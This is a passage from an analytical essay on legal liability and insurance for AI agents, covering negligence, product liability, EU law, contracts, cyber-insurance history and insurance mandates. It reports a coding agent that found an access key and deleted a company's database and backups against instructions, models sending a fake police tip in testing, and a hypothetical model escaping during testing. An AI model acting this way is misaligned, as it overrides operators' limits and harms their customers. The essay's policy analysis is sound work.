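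That sequence is plausible, but the argument about testing fits AI agents poorly. An agent chooses between separate actions, and a single wrong command can delete a database. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents did worse when testers only reworded a request, which is not how a smooth function should behave. The argument that AI is inessential has also weakened since 2024, as companies have given agents more routine work. But many of those companies could still ask an employee to do the job, so wider use does not by itself make AI essential.

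A customary-care rule would be a strange test for an industry with so few members. Medical customs come from many thousands of doctors, but three developers supply most of the business market for foundation models, so they could largely write the standard that juries would apply to them. Choi sees some advantage in a small field because its members can agree on good practice more easily. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, adds that the rule would strengthen people inside the industry who are pushing for safer design. But Choi also doubts that courts should let an occupation govern itself when many of its leaders say that it cannot. Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a profession with its own governing institutions, because changing the standard of care alone is unlikely to change how people build AI.

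### Whose decision, and whose fault

An expert witness can assess a surgeon's decision because the surgeon made it. The developer, deployer and user of an AI agent don't choose its harmful actions. The developer trains the model months earlier, the deployer gives it tools and permissions, and the user types an instruction.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, would focus on the people who design, test and maintain the system. That gives a jury human decisions to assess, but they may all have been reasonable, in which case a negligence rule leaves the loss with the victim. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk of harm to third parties.

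The employment-law rule of *respondeat superior* would close that gap. It makes an employer liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer was careful, and *Insuring emerging risks* names it as one of the four forms of liability most relevant to insurance. Applied to an AI agent, the rule would make the deployer pay whenever the agent did something that a competent employee would not have done. Insurers could then keep the human standard of care without having to identify a person who was careless. But courts generally treat software as a tool, not an employee, so they would have to extend the rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own false statement about refunds. The tribunal held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and did not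 treat the chatbot as an employee.

A claimant must also prove that the defendant's carelessness caused a foreseeable harm. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior argues that AI makes both causation and foreseeability difficult to prove, and the article concludes that nothing about AI is foreseeable and everything is. That conclusion is too sweeping, because negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. By late 2026 anyone could foresee that a coding agent might delete files, even though nobody can predict which obstacle will lead it to do so.

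A developer's liability can depend on who else was involved in the harm. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes the rule that a skilled professional who stands between a manufacturer and a patient can break the chain of causation. A doctor who reviews an AI system's diagnosis may therefore take on liability that would otherwise fall on the developer. An AI agent working alone has no such intermediary. If an outsider tricks it with hidden instructions, the outsider is most to blame but may be impossible to find, so the victim will sue the developer or deployer for failing to prevent the attack. *AI Malpractice* warns that the victim would struggle to prove that the defendant could have foreseen and fixed the weakness.

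The fewest parties could be liable during a developer's own tests, when there are no customers yet. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Even with only one company involved, liability can fail because no one had a guilty mind. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that agents might do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

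### Updates and copies

An AI insurance policy covers a named company, but the model that causes the losses may change while the policy is in force. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with part of this problem by treating a substantially modified product, including one modified by a software update, as newly placed on the market. Insurers could use the same test, but they would have to define "substantial", because changing a few sentences in a model's instructions may affect its behaviour more than moving to a new version does.

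If one copy of a model deletes a database, every company that uses the model has reason to expect the same of its own copy, whereas a surgeon's unusual mistake gives other surgeons no particular reason to expect it of themselves. Once the incident is public, juries may expect all of those companies to guard against it, so one failure can raise the standard of care for thousands of policyholders mid-policy. Claims-made policies do not cover claims that the policyholder should have expected, and an insurer might even argue that this excludes a later claim against a deployer who had read about the failure. The argument is weak, because such clauses normally concern a mistake that the policyholder has already made, but policies written for people do not address failures by other copies of a model.

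### Treating AI as a product

A claimant who cannot find a careless person may do better by arguing that the product was defective. In the United States, commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. For AI, this liability is less strict than it sounds. Every copy of a model version is the same, so a harmful failure usually points to a defect in design rather than manufacture. For design defects, the American Law Institute's guidance has since 1998 called for courts to weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and the claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Dean Ball, a policy writer, acknowledges in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that this test is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

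Proving that a safer design existed is difficult if nobody can explain why the model acted as it did. Geistfeld (2026) writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this opacity has led many scholars to favour strict enterprise liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm their products cause even if nobody proves a defect. He objects that many victims already have insurance. Suppose a product injures people at an average cost of $10 per customer a year, and health insurers already pay for it. If the seller becomes liable, it has to insure the same $10 again. If legal and administrative costs add 54 cents to each dollar, as in the malpractice claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed, the price of the product rises by $15.40. Customers get $10 of this back on average, as double compensation or, if health insurers reclaim their payments, as lower health premiums.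 The other $5.40 is wasted unless liability makes the product safer. Even if precautions cost nothing, liability would have to prevent about 35% of the injuries to be worthwhile.

The true threshold is probably lower, because part of the 54 cents pays for arguments about fault that strict liability would avoid. Geistfeld's objection also applies only to losses that victims have already insured. Medical bills are often insured, but few people carry insurance against an AI agent sending their money to the wrong account.

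Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same health insurance. Health and disability insurers do not charge more to people who use risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid them. Logue would impose enterprise liability when three conditions hold: the AI company can prevent harm most cheaply, consumers will not respond to incentives, and the remaining risk is insurable because accidents are largely independent of one another. A home robot that occasionally knocks someone over might meet all three. Coding agents fit less well, because the businesses that decide which passwords to give them do respond to incentives, and one faulty update can affect every customer at once. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) sensibly recommends analysing each kind of loss separately, so that the rule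 for bodily injury need not apply to other losses.

### The law in December 2026

The largest change is in the EU, where countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product, and that a company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. If a defect injures people, harms them psychologically or destroys their non-professional data, the company is liable without fault, and no contract term can exclude this liability. Victims must still prove the defect and the causal link. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume whichever of the two they have shown to be likely, which partly addresses the problem of opacity.

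The directive still does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the user whose agent sent $10,000 to the wrong account. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who gave their login details to an AI agent would bear any losses themselves.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said the EU's AI Act was enough. One of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, also discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,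 2026). If an AI agent deletes a European business's records, the business can rely on neither directive and must turn to its contracts and national law.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. If courts elsewhere took a similar approach, deployers would struggle to escape liability for a chatbot's words by adding a warning. But the case concerned statements, not actions such as moving money.

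American law is less settled. *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (Henson, 2026) describes how courts used to dismiss claims about algorithms early, citing free speech or Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Courts also resisted calling algorithms products, but recent decisions have begun to change this. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged a fatal car crash. The court decided only that Section 230 did not block the claim, although Hyperdimensional describes the decision as a finding of liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January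 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide are relying on both strict liability and negligence, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. All three cases involve deaths, and courts are much less willing to order compensation for lost money or data.

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Proposals in Congress differ on whether a developer must be at fault to be liable. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for not reasonably restricting its models' ability to hack, which is a negligence rule. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable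 care. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators want both users and makers to face criminal as well as civil liability.

The American Law Institute approved a project on civil liability for AI, led by Geistfeld, in October 2024 (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Unlike the Institute's summaries of existing cases, such a project can recommend rules where the law is still developing (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), though judges would be free to ignore them.

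### An agent deletes a database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company whose customers are vehicle rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it wiped the data and the backups in nine seconds with one call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had been told not to run destructive commands unless asked. The law firm Wilk Auslander's *Nine Seconds* adds that the agent had run into a routine obstacle and found an access key in a configuration file. The rental businesses could not match people arriving to collect vehicles with their bookings. Railway's founder told TechRound that engineers recovered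 the data about 30 minutes after starting work.

Suppose instead that the data had been lost for good, costing PocketOS $100,000 and the rental businesses $200,000.

In a negligence case, a court might compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If having a person approve every deletion costs $500 a year and cuts the chance of this $300,000 loss from 1% to 0.1%, it prevents an average of $2,700 in losses a year, and leaving it out looks careless. But Cursor could also have blocked the command, Railway could have protected the backups, and PocketOS could have kept the key away from the agent. If a jury put 40% of the blame on PocketOS, the company could recover at most $60,000 of its own loss. The case might never reach a jury, because American courts generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between companies that have a contract.

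Malpractice is a prominent exception to that rule, so Choi's question matters in practice. If courts treated AI developers as professionals, PocketOS could sue for its financial loss, and the vendor could not rely on a disclaimer. PocketOS would still have to prove that the vendor had departed from industry custom.

Product liability offers little here. In the United States it mainly covers injuries and damage to other property, and courts disagree about whether data is property. The EU directive covers neither companies' losses nor data used for business.

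That leaves the contracts, and Ball describes how software companies use them to supply products "as-is" and disclaim all liability. If PocketOS paid its vendor $2,400 a year under terms like OpenAI's, which cap recovery at one year's fees, it could recover at most $2,400. Whether PocketOS owes the rental businesses their $200,000 depends on its own terms with them, which may contain a similar cap.

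| Legal route | Main obstacle | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The loss is purely financial | PocketOS and the rental businesses |
| Malpractice, if courts extended it to AI developers | Proof that the vendor departed from custom | The vendor, if PocketOS proved it |
| Product liability, US | Data may not count as property | PocketOS and the rental businesses |
| Product liability, EU | Business data is excluded | PocketOS and the rental businesses |
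| PocketOS's contract with its vendor | The cap on liability | The vendor up to $2,400, PocketOS for the rest |
| The rental businesses' contracts with PocketOS | PocketOS's own disclaimers | PocketOS, up to any cap |

Disclaimers are strongest between businesses. They bind only the parties that agreed to them, so they would not stop an injured stranger from suing the vendor. American sales law also presumes that a clause limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses.

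PocketOS's own insurer might refuse to pay because liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured expected or intended. SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists how this exclusion affects AI losses as one of the questions courts have yet to answer. The exclusion should not apply here, because the insured was PocketOS, which had forbidden the deletion. The agent later wrote a statement that began "I violated every principle I was given", but the agent is not an insured, and a model can generate a confession without having intended anything. An insurer might reply that a company is responsible for what its agents do on purpose, but that argument can fail even when the agent is a person. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that an employer accused of careless supervision could be covered even though its employee had harmed someone deliberately. A deployer that used an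 agent knowing it was almost certain to delete data would have a weaker claim.

Winning this argument would not help PocketOS under a standard general liability policy, which does not count electronic data as property. PocketOS would need cyber or professional cover.

### Licence, reputation, income and conscience

Doctors' premiums barely reflect their own records, so other deterrents must do most to keep them careful. A medical board can revoke a doctor's licence. Hospitals and patients can go elsewhere, which reduces the doctor's income. Most doctors would also find it hard to live with having killed a patient through carelessness. None of these deterrents applies to software. The PocketOS agent lost nothing by confessing, and its confession is no reason to expect the next copy to behave differently.

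The usual reply, which is correct, is that incentives need only reach whoever can change the system. A lift has no conscience, but its manufacturer can improve the brakes and will do so if crashes are expensive enough. The company paying for a loss should therefore be one that could have prevented it. In the PocketOS example, most of the loss would fall on PocketOS and its customers. That gives PocketOS a reason to hide its keys and keep separate backups, but PocketOS cannot make the model obey instructions more reliably. Anthropic and Cursor can, but under the assumed contract the vendor would lose no more than $2,400.

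They also have reputations to protect, and the press named both of them. But a customer who reads about one deleted database does not learn whether a rival's agent deletes databases less often. Licensing is an even weaker deterrent, because most AI developers have no licence to lose, though California's permits for autonomous vehicles are an exception. A regulator would also hesitate to withdraw a popular model, because that would interrupt every business that uses it, including those that use it safely. Suspending a surgeon interrupts only one practice.

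Contracts could move more of the loss to developers. Ball suggests that AI systems negotiate the terms for each commercial use, with developers accepting more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In exchange, developers would gain protection from negligence and product liability suits. This might work well between two businesses that understand the risk. A commenter on the Hyperdimensional essay pointed out, however, that the harder cases involve injured people who have no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for these people, but the businesses would negotiate it without them.

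Conscience can still influence the people who build AI if they have enough control over the product to act on it. At Boeing, according to Choi, the software team gave the program more control over the aircraft late in the design, and management did not tell regulators or pilots. A programmer who worried that the program relied on a single sensor would have needed managers willing to delay the aircraft. Liability gives managers a financial reason to listen only if the company expects to pay when the software fails.

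## Whether insurers would make AI safer

When a company is insured, its insurer pays for most of the harm the company causes. Liability therefore gives the company's managers a reason to prevent harm only if the insurer treats careful and careless customers differently, for example by charging careless ones more. An insurer can reliably pay victims without doing this, and the evidence that insurance compensates victims is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces the number of victims.

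### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued that private insurers can sometimes regulate dangerous conduct better than governments do. A government inspector who misjudges a factory does not pay for the accident, but the factory's insurer does. After collecting the premium, the insurer saves money on every accident it prevents. It can also win customers by finding a cheap precaution, requiring it, and lowering the premium.

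Insurers can also gain from precautions that benefit people other than the customer who takes them. The Cato Institute's condensed version of the article uses the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also protects cars without one. Owners ignore that benefit and buy too few. An insurer that covers many of the cars gains from the general drop in theft, and insurers often give a 20% discount to owners who install Lojack.

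Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing company whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Fire insurers backed it because they paid when buildings burned, so they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the people those goods might hurt.

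American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings that push manufacturers to improve their designs. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) credits such work with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But roads, seat belts and emergency medicine improved over the same period, so the fall does not show how much insurers contributed. Similarly, the fact that anesthesia became safer does not by itself show that studying malpractice claims helped.

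Weil uses this history to criticise plans for AI developers to hire private safety certifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to do so. Weil compares these certifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Under compulsory liability insurance, the assessor would instead be an insurer that pays for its own mistakes. That is an improvement, but insurers also compete for the business of the companies they assess.

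### The insurer's tools

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) sorts insurers' methods into seven categories, including pricing, contract design, loss prevention services, and research. The table lists the five tools most directly relevant to safety, with examples of how an AI insurer might use each.

| Tool | Existing example | Possible use for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | A discount for cars with a hidden transmitter | A lower premium if a person approves large payments |
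| Deductibles | A driver pays the first part of each repair | The deployer pays the first $10,000 of each loss |
| Inspection | Pollution insurers send engineers to landfills | The insurer tests the agent before and during the policy |
| Refusal | Cyber insurers turn away firms that protect accounts only with passwords | No cover for an agent that can delete backups |
| Research | Car insurers' crash tests | Shared tests of defences against hidden instructions |

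Two of these tools mostly restore incentives that insurance itself weakens. Suppose a company can take a precaution that halves a 1% annual chance of losing $100,000. Without insurance, the precaution is worth $500 a year to it. With full cover at a fair premium that reflects the precaution, the premium falls from $1,000 to $500, so even perfect pricing only restores the incentive the company had before it bought insurance. A $10,000 deductible alone restores a tenth of that incentive. Trout reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz regard deductibles as the absence of insurance rather than a way of making it work, but replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour a good deal.

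An insurer can make a solvent company safer than it would be without insurance only by knowing something the company doesn't or paying for something the company wouldn't. It can do both by funding research, but competition between insurers discourages this. Suppose a new testing method costs $1 million to develop and would reduce expected losses by $100,000 at each of 50 companies. No single company would pay for it. An insurer covering all 50 would save $5 million, but if ten insurers each covered five, the one that developed the method would save only $500,000. Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that rivals can copy the method, or wait until it has made those customers safer and then offer them a lower price.

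Avraham and Porat (2023) suggest in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers may profit from greater risk. If an insurer charges 30% more than expected losses, a customer with an expected loss of $1,000 brings in an extra $300. If the expected loss halves, the extra falls to $150. Insurers as a group might therefore prefer a riskier world, although each saves money by preventing losses on policies it has already sold. Other scholars dispute that insurers act on this incentive.

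### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI because it also covers failures of software that changes quickly. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the market to a 2002 California law that required companies to report leaks of personal data. Customers sued, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the market. The government expected insurers to use claims to learn which protections worked, and to reward companies that adopted them.

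The market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff it did little to make computer systems more secure. Companies did not have to report most attacks other than leaks of personal data, so insurers had little evidence of how often those attacks happened. Past attacks were also a poor guide to new ones because attackers changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee the surge in 2019 and 2020 in claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

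Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before.

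Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers often could not learn even from their own claims. After an attack, the insurer usually supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Those lawyers sometimes do not want a record of which safeguards were in place, because people suing the company might obtain it. Trout, who disagrees with them about much else, accepts this point and describes cases in which lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, which reduced its risk of losing a lawsuit but made another attack more likely.

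Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and insurers broadly agree on requiring a few safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. This is plausible, but neither account shows how many companies would have adopted it without an insurer's demand. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers still prefer questionnaires because customers dislike closer inspection. CSIS concludes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never acquired the means to "discipline risk rather than merely price it".

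Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. But an insurer makes money if its premiums are high enough on average, whether or not its customers become harder to attack.

### Studies that measure the effect

The debate over whether cyber insurance makes firms safer draws on evidence of how insurers behave, rather than on comparisons of attacks at insured and uninsured firms. Researchers have measured insurance's effect on safety in other industries, and their findings depend heavily on what they compared.

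Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied traffic deaths and, in Trout's summary, found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers became insured. Jin and Vasserman (2021) found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. These results are compatible because the first concerns having insurance at all, while the second concerns monitoring people who were already insured. Customers are safer when their insurer monitors them, but they may still be no safer than they would be without insurance.

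The research on pollution has the same complication. Trout cites Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) as evidence that insurance reduces serious accidents. They found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% when a state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and owners turned to private insurers. This is good evidence that private insurers prevent more leaks than a fund that charges everyone alike, but the study does not compare insured owners with uninsured ones. Trout finds that insurance helps a little at best with small, frequent pollution, and sometimes makes it worse.

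The best support for a mandate comes from Boomhower (2019), who studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to guarantee their clean-up costs. Environmental damage fell, partly because small producers with poor records went out of business. The rule worked on firms that would otherwise have escaped liability through bankruptcy, so this evidence is more relevant to small AI companies than to the largest developers. It is little help in judging whether an insurer can teach a company to be safer.

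### When prevention outweighs moral hazard

Trout's 2025 article tries to explain why insurance helps in some industries and not in others. Suppose an industry has 10 accidents a year without insurance. Being insured makes companies less careful, and accidents rise to 13. If insurers' inspections and research then prevent 5, the total falls to 8. Trout calls this drop below the uninsured level a net regulatory effect. If insurers prevent only 2, the total is 11, which is worse than having no insurance.

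Insurance can produce a net improvement only if companies would otherwise take too little care. Trout argues that this is true of AI developers, because they are racing for market share and their rivals can copy their safety research. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, but each would prefer that the others pay to prevent accidents. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect rare disasters. The incentive to take care is weakest for large accidents that injure people who aren't customers, because those people can't respond by no longer buying the product. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes.

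Whether insurers correct these problems depends on the policyholder, the size and type of risk, the insurer, and the market. Inspecting one large company costs less than inspecting thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more of an insurer's attention, and an insurer facing a rare catastrophe cannot wait to learn the odds from claims. Trout favours specialist insurers, above all mutuals, which their policyholders own. In a market with few insurers, each keeps more of the benefit of its research. In Switzerland, public monopolies that insure houses spend more on preventing losses than competing insurers do.

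However, Trout argues that a monopoly insurer might avoid research that would raise the legal standard for all its customers, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. The insurer would help the worst companies catch up but have little reason to help the best ones improve. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company's liability does not depend on what its competitors do.

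### A narrow mandate and a broad one

Trout applies this reasoning to two possible laws. The broad one would require many developers and deployers to insure against all sorts of AI harm, with coverage limits of around $100 million. Insurers could exclude catastrophes, and a large company could use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects insurers to compete on price, put little effort into studying the risk, and wait for claims to come in. The largest developers would insure themselves, which would leave their incentives unchanged.

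The narrow law would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. These developers would need at least $2 billion of cover from an independent insurer with a high credit rating, and the policy could not exclude those catastrophes.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
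| Harms covered | Mostly small and frequent | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Likely insurer | Many competing companies | One mutual or compulsory pool |

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million for typical cyber cover of the same size. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Trout sees this as an opportunity for the government to encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they do not, to threaten to make insurers form a pool that would charge them more.

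A mutual might do better than an ordinary insurer because its owners benefit directly from fewer losses. It could borrow engineers from its members and use peer pressure among them, as nuclear operators have done. It would also solve the research problem in the earlier example, since a mutual covering all 50 companies would keep the whole $5 million benefit.

The weak point is that a few competitors would own the body that sets their safety rules. Trout argues that no single member would control its board. But all the members might prefer cheap standards to expensive ones, particularly if they believed a catastrophe was unlikely, and barring captive insurers would not remove that shared interest.

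Weil also supports compulsory insurance, but expects it to do least for the most extreme risks. An insurer that has sold $2 billion of cover loses $2 billion whether the catastrophe costs $2 billion or $100 billion, so the premium does not reflect the difference. Weil responds that many precautions, such as containing a model during tests and securing it against theft, reduce the risk of both smaller and larger catastrophes. That is probably true, but insurance would then reduce the largest risks only as a by-product of covering smaller ones.

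Trout's employer, AIUC, would gain if people trusted insurers more. But AIUC did not fund the research, and under the narrow mandate, a mutual or a pool would provide the compulsory insurance.

### Where the two sides disagree

Schwarcz and Wolff are pessimistic mainly about ordinary insurers competing for customers, while Trout is optimistic mainly about a specialised insurer created with government help. Both sides think that insurers left to themselves will do too little, and even sceptics accept that specialists can reduce losses. The two sides' premises differ on narrower points.

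| Question | Schwarcz and Wolff | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Can an insurer see how safe a customer is? | Rarely; it lacks the expertise, and customers resist inspection | Yes, with continuous monitoring and repeated tests |
| Do crude premiums help? | No; they tell companies that safety does not pay | Yes; they still rise as a company does more |
| Does anyone know which safeguards to require? | There is little agreement beyond testing and audits | Insurers can find some, as they did for cyber risk |
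| What should the government do? | Require reports, audits and tests itself | Require transparency, clarify liability and, if necessary, mandate cover |

The first disagreement is about both what is technically possible and what customers will tolerate. An insurer will test agents thoroughly only if customers do not leave for a rival that asks fewer questions. Customers will be able to choose between Harbor, which plans monitoring, and Testudo, which promises to avoid intrusive audits. If companies with similar businesses but different safeguards pay similar premiums, Schwarcz and Wolff will have been right about the ordinary market.

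Trout is right that a crude premium, based on revenue or usage, discourages activity, but the effect on a large developer would probably be small. At 6% to 10% of the policy limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is 1.2% to 2% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion, which seems unlikely to slow a race for a market that Trout thinks could be worth trillions. The premium would have to be much higher, or depend on safeguards, to change what such a company does.

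Schwarcz and Wolff's own evidence suggests that some useful requirements are not hard to find. They cite an IBM survey in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. Insurers could already require such controls. The survey would be more convincing if it also reported how many companies without a breach lacked these controls.

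Both sides support laws that make companies disclose more about AI risks and safeguards. Congress did not pass a general cyber reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the government's meeting with experts. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require, so their argument is a stronger case for collecting data early than for choosing regulation over insurance.

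### Insurance without liability

In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to a suggestion that encouraging insurance could by itself make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. If the law leaves a loss with the victim, a liability insurer has no claim to pay and no reason to prevent the harm. Requiring companies to buy cover would not change this, because premiums would reflect the claims, which would be small even if the harm was large.

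In the PocketOS example, the vendor's financial incentive to prevent harm depends on its liability under the contract. If the vendor of the coding agent owes at most $2,400 for a $300,000 loss, an insurer that expects one such loss in 100 years will charge it about $24 a year, plus a loading. A safeguard that removed the risk would prevent an average of $3,000 a year in harm but save the vendor only that premium.

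PocketOS could insure its own losses instead, and that insurer would have reason to reduce all the harm to PocketOS. But its contract would be with PocketOS, not with the vendor. Unlike the health insurers in Logue's argument, though, it could ask which AI agent a company uses and charge more for an unreliable one. The vendor of an unreliable agent would then lose sales.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also describe an arrangement that depends less on the courts. The car marketplace eBay Motors repaid defrauded buyers up to $50,000, few of whom could practically have sued the seller. It charged sellers for the programme and could raise the fees of those with bad records or expel them. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly repay a user whose $10,000 went to the wrong account and penalise the developer, because it controls developers' access to its customers. It would have no such power over a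 developer that sold its agents elsewhere.

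## Losses too large for any insurer

Malpractice cover, bonds and margin all depend on someone having enough money to pay for the loss. An AI catastrophe could cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay together, and the worst catastrophes would leave nobody to compensate. Proposals for dealing with such losses borrow from nuclear power, hurricane insurance and the law of punitive damages.

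### Where private capacity ends

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost up to about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They put events like the CrowdStrike outage below that threshold, since they think it cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Their examples of larger losses are the September 11 attacks, at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at about $20 trillion.

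The $50 billion figure is a judgment about how much insurers will risk on AI. They have paid more for dangers they understand better, such as Hurricane Katrina, which cost private insurers well over $50 billion in today's prices. The comparison with September 11 also mixes different kinds of loss. Only about $56 billion of the September 11 total was the direct loss of life and property. Most of the rest was business lost because people were afraid, which a liability policy would not normally cover.

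Insurers added to the damage from the attacks by excluding terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could then no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, so flights and major construction projects stopped until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues think that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers would withdraw in the same way.

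Compensation would be impossible after human extinction, because there would be no victims to pay and no court to order payment. Trout and colleagues accept this, but suggest that insuring smaller losses with related causes may help to control the risk of extinction. Any such benefit would again be only a by-product of that insurance.

### What a developer could pay

When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

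Companies list many remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic knows what cover it has been able to buy. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully pay for even an ordinary loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse other parties' losses without limit.

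Anthropic's own money could cover much larger losses than its insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its funds at $131 billion, more than twice the largest loss that Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover. That would pay for the direct losses of September 11 but for less than 1% of the cost of the pandemic. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and a catastrophe would probably cut off the revenue and investment it needs to pay for that.

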